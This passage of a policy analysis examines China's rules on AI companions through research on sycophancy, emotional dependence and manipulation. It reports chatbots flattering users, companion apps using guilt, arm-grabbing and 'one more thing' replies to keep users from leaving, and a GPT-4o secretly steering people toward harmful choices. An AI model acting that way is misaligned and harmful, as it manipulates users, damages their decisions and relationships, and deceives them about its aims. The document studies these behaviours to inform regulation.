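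The live experiment also lacked a neutral comparison. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot that the user's actions were justified, and they told the other one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, not from flattery making them less so. A balanced chatbot that asked questions and reserved judgement would probably fall somewhere in between, and a comparison with it would be more useful to a regulator. The effect of ordinary catering is probably smaller than the effect shown in the table.

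A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either outcome, so making a companion colder would not solve the problem if it still agreed with everything. The replies were also just as persuasive when participants believed that an AI had written them. Article 18 of the Measures relies heavily on reminding people that they are talking to AI, but on this evidence, the reminders would do little to protect them from catering.

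The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute, and that person's point of view, significantly less often, which may explain the effect. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a provider could easily measure how often its chatbot mentions the other person. If a companion chatbot discusses a user's marriage for a month and hardly ever mentions what the spouse might think, an inspector has good reason to look further.

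### Benchmarks in 2026

Newer tests cover more models and more kinds of sycophancy, but none of those below examines a Chinese companion app. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) takes its questions from online searches, so it concerns sycophancy about facts, the kind that item 5 is least likely to cover. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is about how users evaluate sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, where a reply can please them and still be wrong.

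*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 posts in which the community blamed the poster. Its method, adapted from Cheng and colleagues' earlier ELEPHANT benchmark, marks each reply for three faults: validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing of the situation. The researchers gave each model every post twice, once through the consumer app and once through the developer interface.

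Anyone testing for excessive catering would have to make the same distinction between the bare model and the app built on it. A laboratory that tests the model without the app's persona, instructions and memory might pass a service whose characters flatter everybody, or fail one whose provider had corrected the flattery through instructions. To apply item 5 fairly, a tester would have to talk to the app's characters over several weeks, as a user does.

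### Excessive compared with what?

The Measures give no standard for judging how much catering is too much, so even a perfect measurement of catering would not settle the question. Just Security points out that comfort that is harmless to one person can make another dependent. Xin Yanyan counts flattery and excessive accommodation among the things good governance should prevent, but adds that someone must still turn such principles into design requirements that others can audit.

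A friend is the most natural comparison, since companion apps sell something like friendship. Friends do take sides, and most people would think less of one who didn't. But friends also get bored, have their own opinions and know the other people involved. A therapist is more disciplined, and is warm towards the person but slow to approve of their plans. This would be a strange standard for a companion, though. Cui Jingzi argues that a service used for something like counselling should state clearly that it has no professional qualifications, and it seems odd to require that disclaimer and then punish the provider because its service doesn't behave like a therapist.

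The third possible standard is what the user would endorse on reflection. Someone might enjoy hearing at midnight that their boss is an idiot, then wish the next morning that the chatbot had told them not to send an angry email. This is the best standard in principle, because it respects differences between people and allows that they may regret what they enjoyed, but it is also the hardest to observe. Cui's proposal to give users separate controls over the features that affect the strength of the emotional bond would help. A provider could extend this to candour by asking people, at a calm moment, how frank they want their companion to be. Some will ask for pure flattery even then, and it isn't obvious that a regulator should call that excessive.

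Suppose a user who has had a miserable day pastes in a poem and asks a companion chatbot to say something nice about it. Praising the poem is not excessive by any standard, and it harms no relationship. A friend would do the same, a therapist might, and the user is unlikely to regret it later. The same praise would be a problem if the user had asked for an honest opinion before spending their savings on printing a book of their poems.

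The second case is a woman who writes that she has decided to cut off her parents after a quarrel about money. The standards differ here, since a loyal friend may well tell her she is right, while a therapist would ask what happened and whether it had happened before. The history matters because some people have very good reasons to leave their families, and a chatbot that always urged reconciliation would fail them badly. So the estrangement alone does not prove that the companion catered too much, even though item 5 mentions damage to relationships. Better evidence is whether the companion asked about the history, mentioned how her parents might see things, or pointed out that she could wait a week. If it simply applauded her decision, a regulator would have a reasonable case, especially if she would otherwise have made up with her parents, though that would be very hard to prove.

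Sycophancy is harder still to judge when a user is grieving. A widower might ask a companion chatbot whether his wife would have forgiven him for not being at the hospital. Nobody knows, and nearly any friend would say yes. Calling that sycophancy would be heartless. But if he asks every night for a year and always gets the same soothing answer, the comfort may be keeping him from talking to his children, who miss her too. The pattern might be harmful even though each reply is harmless. An evaluator who scores single messages, as the benchmarks above mostly do, could not detect it.

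For disputes between people, though, a tester can check for catering without choosing a standard. The 第一财经 reporter changed only the supposed author of the article, and the score changed. A tester could do the same with a family quarrel by giving the companion the same facts twice, once as the daughter tells them and once as the mother does. If the companion tells each of them that she is right and the other is unreasonable, it is catering to whoever is talking, and the tester doesn't need to know who was at fault. The test would not show how much of this is excessive, since human friends do it too, but it would give a standards body a number on which to set a limit.

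## Emotional dependence and harm to real relationships

Item 5 of Article 8 forbids providers from excessively catering to users and from inducing emotional dependence or addiction. On the most likely reading, a regulator would have to show that a user is dependent, that the provider caused the dependence, and that the user's real relationships suffered. Psychologists can measure dependence fairly well, but they know much less about what causes it and hardly anything about how often it ends a friendship or a marriage.

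### Use, attachment, dependence and addiction

Suppose a woman chats with a companion character on the train home. Even an hour of this counts only as use. It becomes a habit when she opens the app without deciding to. She is attached to the character if she is fond of it and would be sad to lose it, and she relies on it if she regularly takes her worries to it. She is emotionally dependent only if she finds it hard to do without, such as when she can't settle after a bad day until she has talked to it, or feels distressed whenever she tries to cut down. In addiction, which is more serious still, she has lost control of her use and carries on even though it is damaging her work, health or family.

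Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, define emotional dependence in much the same way, as reliance accompanied by emotional disruption or reduced control. They point out that two people who talk to a chatbot equally often can rely on it to very different degrees.

Item 5 refers to emotional dependence (情感依赖) or 沉迷. Translators render 沉迷 as "addiction", but it is an everyday word for being too absorbed in something, such as video games. Articles 10 and 18 are about excessive dependence, which implies that some dependence is acceptable. Item 5 has no such qualifier, so read literally, it covers even mild dependence if the company induced it and it damaged the user's relationships.

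### What the scales measure

Most scales for problematic use of technology descend from the diagnostic criteria for drug addiction and behavioural disorders. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, list the usual signs:

- preoccupation with the activity
- distress when it is unavailable
- needing more of it for the same satisfaction
- losing control over the time spent
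- doing worse at work or with other people
- losing interest in other things
- using it to escape a low mood

They also cite the researcher Kardefelt-Winther, who warned before ChatGPT's release against treating frequent use as a problem when the person is in control and functioning normally.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the best-known trial of chatbots and well-being, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The trial used four self-report scales.

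| Outcome | Scale | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | Feeling lonely and isolated | 1 to 4 |
| Socialising | LSNS-6 | Engagement with family and friends | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | Distress at being separated from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | PCUS | Excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences | 1 to 5 |

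The Measures do not adopt these scales or any other, and they set no score above which a user counts as dependent. The choice of score would matter a lot, because participants in the trial averaged only 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after one week. A threshold of 2 would probably count a fair number of ordinary users as dependent, while a threshold of 4 would count hardly anyone.

### Why lonely users prove little

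"Induce" (诱导) means that the provider led the user into dependence. Showing that many of a service's users are lonely or dependent does not prove this, because they may have been that way before they started using it. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 90% of the students in one sample of companion chatbot users were lonely, against 53% in comparable student populations. Loneliness could have led them to the chatbot, or the chatbot could have made them lonelier.

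Selection alone can produce a large gap in loneliness between people who use companion apps and people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely and that a companion app has no effect on anyone. If 40% of the lonely people and 5% of the others download it, the app has 80 lonely users and 40 who aren't lonely. Two-thirds of its users are then lonely, compared with about 14% of the people who never downloaded it, so users are nearly five times as likely to be lonely.

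Reverse causation can mislead researchers even when they follow the same people over time. A man whose friends move away one by one may use a chatbot a little more each month because he is getting lonelier, and researchers could mistake his chatbot use for the cause of his loneliness. Repeated surveys help by showing which changed first, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as losing a job, that affects loneliness and chatbot use at different speeds.

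Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot. For item 5, the most useful trial would give everyone a chatbot and randomly vary its design, because the rule concerns what the provider did. But no ethics committee would approve a year-long attempt to make isolated people dependent. The trials are therefore short and mild, and the studies of heavy, long-term users are mostly surveys, which can't establish cause.

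### What randomised trials found

The trial that best tests whether chatbots "induce" emotional dependence took place in Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, talked about themselves, simulated emotions and expressed personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

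On scales from 0 to 100, people given a relationship-seeking version scored about 6 points higher than people given a relationship-avoiding one, both on sadness when conversations ended and on desire to seek AI companionship in future. People initially found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

Kirk and colleagues regard this combination as a warning sign, because people who are becoming dependent on something often keep wanting it while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when people also talk to the chatbot about personal matters.

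This is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, which is part of what a regulator would need, but it is weaker evidence of dependence. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to be sad about losing something pleasant. A month of use also had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

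Two findings complicate any rule about chatbot design. Attachment was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version because the most extreme one put people off, so a provider that toned down a gushing character might make users more attached to it. Memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference, which is surprising given how much Chinese commentators emphasize it. It may matter more over a year of long conversations than over a month of short ones.

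In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

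People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month more dependent (a coefficient of 0.10) and lonelier (0.03), and they socialised less (−0.05). These associations are small. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so those who were already becoming dependent may have talked for longer.

In a randomised comparison, the engaging voice produced less emotional dependence than text (−0.11), even though the researchers had designed it to be warmer. However, this comparison adjusts for time spent, and people talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. If a warmer voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that effect. Dropout also weakens the result. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025),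 so fewer than four in ten finished.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users, running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveying 4,076 people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never showed signs of loneliness, dependence or affection towards the chatbot. Such signs were common in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. The signs mostly held steady or declined over time, but they increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the increase. An average over all users could easily hide serious harm to this small group, and item 5 does not specify how many people a service must harm before it breaks the rule.

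*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) uses the same trial to argue that dependence can grow out of routine use. Participants said at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned personal conversations, the preference for people fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had a smaller effect (down 5.4% and up 9.5%), and non-personal ones had almost none. Five minutes a day with a general assistant that had not been set up as a companion was enough to produce these changes.

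Preferring AI is different from depending on it, despite the paper's title. In this trial, people assigned personal conversations scored slightly lower on the emotional dependence scale than people who could talk about any topic they liked. They had become more willing to confide in ChatGPT without feeling that they needed it. A regulator who used preference as the test would conclude that personal conversations induce dependence, when the scale would lead to the conclusion that they reduce it.

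Only one of these trials compared a companion app with a non-chatbot activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Chatbot users wanted company and support more than word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

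Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group were still using Replika, while 62% of the other group were still playing word games. This is evidence against the claim that companion apps hook everyone who tries them. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and the apps could still be dangerous even if most people who try them stop, as is true of some drugs.

### What happens over a year

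The longer studies include people who chose to use chatbots, often heavily, so they are more realistic but worse at showing cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the four surveys were four months apart and that 979 people completed them all. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. People whose social use rose then tended to feel more isolated four months later.

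This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, but the result came from a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

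*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, a dedicated companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who chatted more intensively at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each additional standard deviation of contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link through lower contact of about 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured contact only in the second survey, so it can't show that contact fell. The same result would appear if the more intense users already had few friends.

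Nearly 63% of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Heavier users were less likely to return, so the study could have missed some of the worst cases. But 108 of the 439 who returned had stopped using the chatbot, which means many people can give up a companion within a year.

Suh and colleagues followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which social and emotional use of chatbots had increased attachment but not dependence. People with stronger motives for using AI, whether practical or social, reported more problematic use a year later. This link was explained mainly by using AI to manage feelings and personal difficulties, and less by how often people used it. If this is right, hours of use are a poor way to identify the users most at risk, though providers can measure hours much more easily than emotional reliance. But the researchers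 measured problematic use only at the end, so some of it may have been there from the start. They also left out the questions about failed attempts to cut down and irritability when unable to use AI, which are among the clearest signs of dependence.

A Finnish group compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people over time. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users wrote more and more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on their past posts reduces selection bias, but it can't account for events they never mentioned online, such as a bereavement.

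### Evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness

Some of the evidence for benefits is experimental too. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week, people consistently felt less lonely after each use. They also underestimated how much it would help, which suggests they weren't just reporting what they expected to feel.

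These are effects on how people feel soon after a conversation, and they may bring no lasting benefit. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during conversations, though by less each week, and left their emotional health unchanged after a month. But a person who feels less lonely for an hour every evening has still gained something, even if a monthly questionnaire can't detect it.

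The most relevant Chinese evidence on adults is also fairly encouraging. Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou between March and May 2026, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a short loneliness scale. The difference was larger for people with few family and friends to turn to (1.6 points) than for people with many (0.7). Among users, though, each additional point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness.

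Companionship was associated with less loneliness and dependence with more, which supports the Measures' decision to permit companionship but forbid inducing dependence. However, this is a single survey of volunteers. Older people who manage to use a chatbot may be more capable and sociable in ways the researchers didn't measure, and loneliness may lead users to become dependent.

Studies disagree about whether the loneliest people gain or lose most from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among very lonely people. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found the reverse on Character.AI, where companions seemed to reinforce loneliness in users with small social networks.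 The studies covered different services, countries and ages, so both findings could be correct. Under item 5, benefits don't offset harms, so a provider can't defend itself by showing that its average user is happier.

### The Chinese survey figures

Commentators in China often cite two surveys of children to support the rules. 董碧辉's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), a newspaper commentary, cites a Wenzhou hospital team's survey of more than 40,000 school pupils, which found that about 13% used AI so much that it interfered with normal life. In the other survey, by the China Youth and Children Research Center, over 20% of pupils said that when something troubled them they wanted to talk only to AI. Just Security adds that a similar share tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

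These figures are worrying, but they show very little about adults. Children have less self-control and different friendships, and their parents and teachers control much of their time. The surveys also cover AI in general, so a pupil who copies homework from a chatbot every night may count as dependent without being emotionally attached to it. Neither survey compares pupils before and after they started using AI, so neither can show that a chatbot induced dependence.

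Most users are nevertheless adults. Just Security cites an estimate that about 65% of AI companion users in China are aged 18 to 24. 董碧辉 describes users with typical symptoms of addiction, including withdrawal and loss of control, but gives no figure for adults. The Guangzhou survey does cover adults, but it came out in November 2026, too late to have influenced the rules. These figures don't justify protecting adults from dependence, though the CAC may have had good reasons to do so.

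### Four kinds of harm to relationships

Item 5 requires both that the provider induced dependence and that the user's real relationships were damaged. Such damage could mean at least four things, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

Of the possible harms, the loss of time with other people has the most evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users saw less of other people, and Fang and colleagues found the same for people who used ChatGPT longer. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, links heavier use to smaller social networks, but notes that people with few friends may turn to chatbots to fill the gap. The trials can't settle this because they tested such small amounts of use. Three hours a day might take the place of a friendship even though ten minutes doesn't. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, treats displacement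 and dependence-like use as documented for some groups of users, but not yet quantified as causal effects across the population.

Dependence on chatbots could plausibly weaken social skills, but this is mostly untested. Sixth Tone reports law professor Zhang Linghan's view that such dependence can erode people's ability to resolve conflicts and build deep relationships. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* suggests that constant, low-pressure support from AI may make dealing with people feel more uncomfortable. However, Aalto University's announcement of the Finnish study says that some interviewees used a chatbot to practise difficult conversations before having them with people such as their supervisor at work. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social interactions, and the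 chatbot users' answers did not differ significantly from those of the word-game players. That study lasted three weeks, which may be too short for social skills to change.

Users may also come to expect too much of people. A husband who wants to talk about his own day may start to seem selfish compared with a tireless chatbot. The shift in preferences that Shi and colleagues found comes closest to randomised evidence of this, although wanting to confide in AI isn't the same as being disappointed in one's husband. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are also relevant, since a single flattering conversation made people less willing to repair a real quarrel.

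There is least evidence for actual estrangement, such as a couple separating or a son no longer phoning his mother. The trials were too short and too mild to produce it. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups to control for outside stress and found that a break-up was not associated with more chatbot use afterwards, but this doesn't show whether chatbot use leads to break-ups. There are individual stories, but *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of companion users recruited on Reddit, rightly cautions that users' own accounts can't establish whether AI displaces human relationships or produces dependence.

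Damage to relationships is difficult for a regulator to address. Estrangement is the clearest example, but nobody has measured how often chatbots cause it. Lost time together is the best-documented effect, but seeing a friend once a month instead of twice isn't obviously damage. It could be if the friend minds, and the friend's view should probably count, because a relationship can suffer even when the user is content.

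### Three difficult users

A childless widower of 78 whose closest friends have died might talk to a companion chatbot every evening and panic when the app is down. He would probably score as dependent on any of the scales above. But it would be hard to say which relationship the provider had damaged, since he had almost none left. On the most likely reading of item 5, the provider would not have broken the rule. The Guangzhou survey suggests that people like this widower may benefit most.

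The answer would change if he used to play cards with his neighbours on Thursdays and now stays in to chat. An inspector would want to know whether he stopped before or after he got the app, and whether the companion ever encouraged him to go. If he would have made new friends without the app, he has lost something important, but item 5 seems to protect only existing relationships.

The second user is a woman who chats for five hours a day and says it has made her more confident. That much use is alarming but doesn't by itself show dependence. *Chatbot Companionship* found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. She might belong to a group it calls "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who scored high on problematic use. The trials offer almost no guidance on use this heavy, because the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

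Her confidence is relevant but should be checked against her behavior. If she has started speaking up at work and going to parties, the companion may be improving her relationships, and a regulator has no case under item 5. If she feels confident only with the character and has stopped answering her sister's messages, she has some signs of dependence without noticing them. A simple test would be to ask her to take a week off from the companion. If she is dependent, she would struggle to do it, rather than just being annoyed as someone with a time-consuming hobby would be.

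The third user leaves his partner for a character. This clearly damages a relationship, but it is unclear what caused the break-up. Participants in the Finnish interviews often said they had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. He may have started chatting because he was already unhappy, in which case his use of the companion was a result of the relationship failing. He may also not be dependent on the character at all, if he could give it up and simply prefers it.

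The conversations are the best evidence. The provider has a good defence if the user complained about his partner for months before the character said anything against her. Its defence is poor if he began by describing an ordinary, fairly happy relationship and the character kept telling him that his partner didn't understand him, asked him to keep their conversations secret and said it was hurt whenever he spent an evening with her.

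## Emotional manipulation and unreasonable decisions

段, 王 and colleagues call item 6 of Article 8 the red line on manipulating decisions, and expect it to cover improper steering of purchases and investment advice. Item 6 protects people whom item 5 would miss. For example, a companion chatbot that persuades a lonely man to give up his savings could violate item 6 even if he isn't dependent on it and has no friendships it could damage.

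### The four elements

A regulator has to show that the provider used emotional manipulation or something similar, that this induced a decision, that the decision was unreasonable, and that it damaged the user's lawful rights and interests.

The December draft dealt with unreasonable decisions and emotional harm in separate items. One banned inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps", even if no damage resulted. Another banned emotional manipulation that harmed users' dignity or mental health, whether or not it led to a decision. William Fry, a law firm, thought the draft would give regulators authority over certain patterns of "intimacy design". The final text moves emotional manipulation into the item on decisions and adds the damage requirement. So a character that spends months making a user feel worthless, without getting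 them to do anything, now falls outside item 6. Item 2, which bans content such as verbal abuse that harms mental health, would cover only the cruder cases.

Researchers have drawn up fairly concrete lists of emotional manipulation tactics. The list in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) includes fear, guilt, shame, anger and flattery. It counts flattery as a tactic when praise makes users like the chatbot more and resist it less. A compliment may therefore be harmless until the chatbot follows it with a request for money.

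The phrase "similar means" is vaguer. The CAC dropped "misleading information" from the list, which suggests that a plain lie about a price does not count. A lie about feelings, such as a character claiming to be ill with worry about the user, is much closer to the example the text gives.

Inducement means that the manipulation changed what the user did. Someone who was going to renew a subscription anyway was not induced to renew it, even if the character begged them to. A single conversation will rarely show whether the begging changed the user's decision. But app companies often test different messages on randomly chosen users, and records of those tests would show how many extra renewals the begging produced.

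The hardest element to apply is the unreasonable decision, because the Measures do not say who decides what counts as unreasonable. If officials ask what a sensible person would do, they may condemn other people's tastes. For example, many people would consider any money spent on virtual clothes for a chatbot wasted. If users judge their own decisions afterwards, hindsight distorts their judgment, since people regret sensible investments that lost money.

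Cui Jingzi would instead examine how the user reached the decision and whether their expressed will was voluntary and genuine. On this view, dependence gradually weakens a person's ability to deliberate, so a provider shouldn't escape responsibility just because the user knew they were talking to AI. This is the most workable test, but it makes the word "unreasonable" almost redundant, because a manipulated decision is never fully voluntary. A regulator could give the word some meaning by also requiring that the decision clearly went against the user's own aims.

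The damage requirement narrows the clause less than it appears to. "Lawful rights and interests" is a standard phrase in Chinese legislation and easily includes money. Item 6 sets no minimum, so as written, a loss of 10 yuan is enough. The requirement does exclude manipulation that fails and decisions that hurt only other people. It probably also excludes wasted time, unless the user loses a great deal of it.

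### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a company wants a user of its chatbot app to buy an annual subscription. It persuades him if it truthfully points out that a year costs less than twelve single months. It nudges him if it preselects the annual plan but lets him easily deselect it. It deceives him if it falsely claims that the price will rise tomorrow. It manipulates him if it has his chatbot character sob that he doesn't care about her. It coerces him if it threatens to erase his two years of conversations with her unless he pays.

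The philosopher Robert Noggle gave an influential account of manipulation in a 1996 article, *Manipulative Actions*. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions less appropriate to the situation. A belief should fit the evidence, a desire should fit the person's reasons, and an emotion should fit what is happening. Making a driver afraid of an icy road is fine because the road is dangerous, but making him feel guilty for cancelling an app is manipulative because he has done nothing wrong.

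On this account, deception is closely related to manipulation because it pushes beliefs away from the evidence. Coercion instead makes the alternatives worse, so the user who pays to save his conversations may be thinking perfectly clearly. A nudge is manipulative if it exploits the user's inattention, but not if it helps him notice something relevant.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden aim, often by exploiting biases and emotional weaknesses. This definition suits a chatbot that secretly earns commission, but it fits guilt badly, because people can see that someone is making them feel guilty and still give in. Item 6 does not mention secrecy, so Noggle's account suits it better. However, Noggle judges manipulators by their own view of what the other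 person should feel, and it is unclear what a chatbot's view would be. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking whether the emotion fits the facts.

Article 10 uses a different phrase, controlling users' psychology (控制用户心理), for one of the goals a service may not have. Control is better understood as a lasting condition that manipulation, deception and coercion can each help produce than as another technique. The closest human parallel is a controlling partner who, over months, decides whom the other person sees and what they think of themselves. One manipulative sale isn't control in this sense, but a character might be controlling a user if the user consults it before every decision and it punishes disagreement with coldness.

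### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence of manipulation in real companion apps concerns the small decision of whether to stop chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Users of three services did so in 12% to 23% of conversations, and were more likely to the longer they had been talking.

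The researchers then tested six popular apps. On each app, they had GPT-4o play a user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a character and then saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked the manipulative ones. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

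The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character. In 13%, the character restrained the user, for example by grabbing their arm, which some users may want in role-play. The test didn't include real users or long relationships, and it used apps from Google Play, which does not operate in mainland China. But the manipulative replies appeared almost immediately, before the character could have learned anything about the user.

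To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
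| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a polite farewell did. According to the abstract, they increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure is so high mainly because people who got the polite farewell wrote almost nothing. Even the most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer.

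Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable effect, but people had known the character for only 15 minutes and had little reason to feel guilty. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself. In another experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

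De Freitas and colleagues also showed the replies to 1,137 people and asked how they would react. The needy reply and the arm-grabbing reply made people much more inclined to give up the app and to warn others about it. The promise of one more thing had no significant effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The tactic that kept people chatting longest was therefore among the least resented, so a regulator who waited for complaints would mostly hear about less effective tactics.

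None of these tactics would violate item 6, because another minute of chat doesn't harm anyone's rights. Article 19, the rule on letting users leave, covers them much better, since a regulator doesn't have to prove emotional manipulation, an unreasonable decision or damage. The draft version applied only to emotional companionship services and barred providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave, but it didn't mention continued interaction. The final article covers every service under the Measures and names continued interaction as a method of obstruction, which both the arm-grabbing and the "one more thing" use.

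It is less clear when a user has asked to leave. "I'm off to bed" is not obviously one of the keywords mentioned in the Japanese translation, but De Freitas and colleagues detected goodbyes accurately with a list of just 60 expressions, including misspellings, so providers can hardly claim that detection is too difficult. Under a strict reading, the app would have to shut down as soon as someone typed "goodnight", which would be unreasonable if the user wanted a reply. One friendly reply that asks for nothing should be acceptable. Cui's list of banned designs would include guilt that obstructs leaving and promises of exclusivity that induce irrational spending.

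### Experiments on larger decisions

Sabour and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can steer people towards choices that are bad for them. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about either money (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop) or feelings (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

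A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options. It received 100 points if it succeeded and none if the person chose well. A third version had the same aim and was also given a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Secret aim | Secret aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
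| Money: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Feelings: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Feelings: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on money, which makes the gap smaller but still large.)

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates, so a chatbot with a secret aim could steer people without being taught psychological tactics. This matters for item 6, which names a method, emotional manipulation, rather than an aim. A companion that quietly recommends whatever pays its provider best could do as much damage as one that acts distressed, but it would be harder to bring under the clause. The draft's terms "algorithmic manipulation" and "misleading information" would have fitted it better.

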